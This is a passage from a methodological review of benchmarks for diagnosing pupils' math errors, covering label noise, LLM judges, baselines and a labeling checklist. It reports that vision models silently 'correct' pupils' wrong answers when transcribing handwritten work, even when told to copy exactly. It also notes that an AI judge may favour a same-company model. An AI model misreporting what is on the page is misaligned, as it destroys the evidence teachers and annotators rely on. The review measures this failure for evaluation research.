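The first term covers items where the model and the label are both right, and the second covers items where both are wrong but happen to match. With *e* = 0.1, *K* = 7 and *q* = 0.9, the terms are 0.81 and about 0.002, so a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 81%.

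| True accuracy | Score with 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 55% | 49% |
| 80% | 76% | 72% | 65% |
| 90% | 86% | 81% | 72% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Label errors of this kind lower every score and shrink the gaps between models, but on average they don't change how the models rank. With 10% of labels wrong and seven categories, a true gap of 10 points becomes about 8.8 points.

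Under the same formula, labels of very different accuracy can produce the same human score. ScratchMath's 78.4% could mean that only the labels are wrong, 21.6% of the time, that only the people are wrong that often, or that both are right about 88% of the time. If people and labels are equally accurate, ErrorRadar's 60.7% means each is right about 77% of the time.

Real label errors are rarely independent of models' mistakes. Suppose the teachers always put one kind of unit error in the wrong category, which affects 10% of the items. A model that makes the same mistake but no others scores 100%, while a model that makes no mistakes scores 90%. Such shared errors are more likely when the teachers anchor on a model's drafts.

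Label errors can affect models unevenly. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* examines a test in which systems identify the meaning of a word in a sentence. Successive corrections to the test labels raised the scores of leading language models by ten points. Older systems gained barely one point from the only correction whose effect on them the study isolates. Once systems pass 90% on this test, label errors largely determine their ranking.

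The other study, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), warns against building a hard test from items that models get wrong, because models are also marked wrong on items whose labels are wrong. In a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, model judges marked 23.2% of the labels as wrong. Correcting for this raised the best model's score from 42.5% to 53.0%. Someone who picks the ScratchMath items that a strong model fails should therefore relabel them before calling them difficult.

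Builders can estimate the ceiling directly from an audit. For *TamilEOT*, the listener's checks suggested that 99.3% of labels were right where two sources of labels agreed, and 93.5% where they didn't. Weighting the two groups by size gives 97.1% overall. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors weren't yet limiting its score.

### Scoring written explanations

A correct explanation can be worded in many ways, so researchers usually have another model compare each explanation with the reference. ScratchMath used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Song and colleagues checked 70 of its decisions by hand and found 62 correct (88.6%), while people agreed with one another in 91.4% of cases. Assuming the human figure comes from the same 70 cases, the difference is two cases, and the 95% intervals are about 79% to 94% for the judge and 83% to 96% for people. The check therefore can't show whether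 the judge is as good as a person or clearly worse.

The judge's main failure is rejecting plausible causes that the teachers hadn't listed, which makes good models look worse than they are. In the sample of 100 failed explanations from o4-mini, the judge or the reference was wrong in 16. Since about 28% of o4-mini's explanations failed, correcting all such cases could raise its score by four or five points. Correcting wrongly accepted explanations would lower the score, but the hand check suggests that these were less common.

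Using one model to judge another can also be circular. *Modernizing Ground Truth* warns that a judge may share the tested model's flaws, and may favour answers that cite authorities or have polished formatting. On ScratchMath, o3-mini gave its highest marks to o4-mini, from the same company. o4-mini was a strong model and may have fully deserved them, but checking with a second judge from another company would have been cheap, since marking the whole benchmark cost less than $10.

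Lucy and colleagues scored answers on DrawEduMath by a majority vote of three judge models from different companies. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, so they ranked answers much as people did. However, two of the judges were also among the tested models, and a correlation doesn't show how often the final right-or-wrong verdicts were correct.

A better check would cover about 300 decisions, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points at ScratchMath's level of accuracy. It should include both accepted and rejected explanations from several models, and people should judge them without seeing the verdicts. It should also report results separately for different kinds of schoolwork. In a study cited in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, models that graded mathematics reached a kappa of 0.90 on arithmetic but only about 0.47 on conceptual drawings.

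### What the models' scores show

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Song and colleagues report that random guessing would score 12.5% in the classification task, which would be right for eight equally likely categories. With seven, it should be 14.3%. A stricter baseline is always choosing the most common category, "problem comprehension" for primary school and "calculation" for middle school.

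| Method | Primary school | Middle school |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, as published | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Random guessing among seven categories | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Always the most common category | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 40.1% | 47.3% |
| Best of the 16 models | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| People | 78.4% | 81.5% |

On the middle-school items, the best model scored only 2.5 points higher than it would have by giving the same answer every time. With 241 items, the margin of error is about 6 points, so this isn't evidence that any of the models could classify those errors. Comparing the models with the published chance score hides this problem. Reporting accuracy by category would reveal it, because a model that always gives the same answer scores zero in every category but one.

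Some models came close to giving the same answer for every item. Yan and colleagues found that on ErrorRadar, the five open-source models with the highest recall on calculation errors chose "calculation" for over 80% of items. One of them had 100% recall on calculation errors and 2% on reasoning errors.

All these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, because models have improved so much since the tests were run. ErrorRadar's main comparison uses models from 2024, the best of which, GPT-4o, scored 53.1% on error categories. The newest models in ScratchMath date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published ScratchMath results for late-2026 models.

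Lucy and colleagues' study covers somewhat newer models, all released in 2025, and helps explain where errors in diagnosis come from. All 11 models were worse at describing what was on the page when the pupil's work contained an error. Among answers to the same problem, the gap ranged from 6 points for GPT-5 to 10 for Llama 4 Scout. The gap remained when the researchers redrew the pages neatly, so poor handwriting wasn't the main reason.

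The models' mistakes seem to have come partly from treating the work as correct. When Lucy and colleagues tested four of the models for this, between 29% and 35% of the wrong descriptions of faulty work matched what pupils with correct answers had drawn or written. Giving the models a teacher's description of the page improved their answers about errors, but these were still worse than their answers to other questions. On yes-or-no questions about correctness, some models did barely better than chance.

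Evidence from late 2026 shows that at least some newer models still do this. *DiploMat* (2026) tests whether ten models copy handwritten arithmetic faithfully. It includes 232 solutions from FERMAT in which the only inserted error is a wrong whole number after an equals sign. Each of the ten models wrote the correct number instead of the one on the page, in 7% to 32% of readings. In the main tests, an instruction to copy exactly brought only two of the ten below the study's threshold for this behaviour. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) also reports that models corrected students' mistakes while transcribing.

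A model that misreads a pupil's 7 × 8 = 54 as 7 × 8 = 56 can't diagnose the error, however well it understands pupils. Builders can separate reading errors from diagnostic errors by testing models on both the photograph and a transcription that a teacher has checked. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, 2026) similarly traces each disagreement between a model and the instructors to either a misreading or a misuse of the marking rules. A model that drafts transcriptions for annotators may also silently correct the pupil's error, removing the evidence they need.

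Raw scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable either. The best model in Lee and colleagues' study scored 54.5%, only slightly above the best middle-school score on ScratchMath, but it had to choose from 55 misconceptions, so random guessing would have scored under 2%. The models in that study did worst on conceptual errors, as most models did on ErrorRadar's knowledge errors. ErrorRadar's experts also did worst on knowledge errors, so low scores in such a category may reflect unreliable labels as much as weak models.

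### A checklist for published labels

The right-hand column applies each question to ScratchMath.

| Question | A good answer | ScratchMath |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence of the cause did annotators see? | The pupil's working, and ideally other answers by the same pupil | An image of the scratch paper |
| Can users read the category definitions and boundary rules? | The full guideline, with borderline examples | The paper gives only the category names |
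| What happened when nobody could determine the cause? | Annotators had a label for this, and the items remain available | The team removed the items |
| Did annotators see a model's draft? | No, or the builder measured the effect on a blind subset | GPT-4o drafted every label |
| How well did annotators agree before discussion on new items? | A coefficient with an interval, and results by category | Over 90% on 30 questions that the teachers discussed and labelled again |
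| What did the builder remove? | Counts by reason and category | About half the items, with no separate counts |
| Has anyone audited a random sample blind? | New experts, an error rate with an interval, and a reason for each difference | The paper reports no such audit |
| Who produced the human scores? | Their background, their instructions and the number of items | The paper gives only the scores |
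| What would a constant answer score? | The share of the most common category, alongside results by category | The paper gives a chance score of 12.5% |
| How did the builder check the judge of written explanations? | Several hundred decisions, with results for different models | 70 decisions |
| Do the labels predict anything about the pupils? | A test on later answers by the same pupils | The paper reports no such test |
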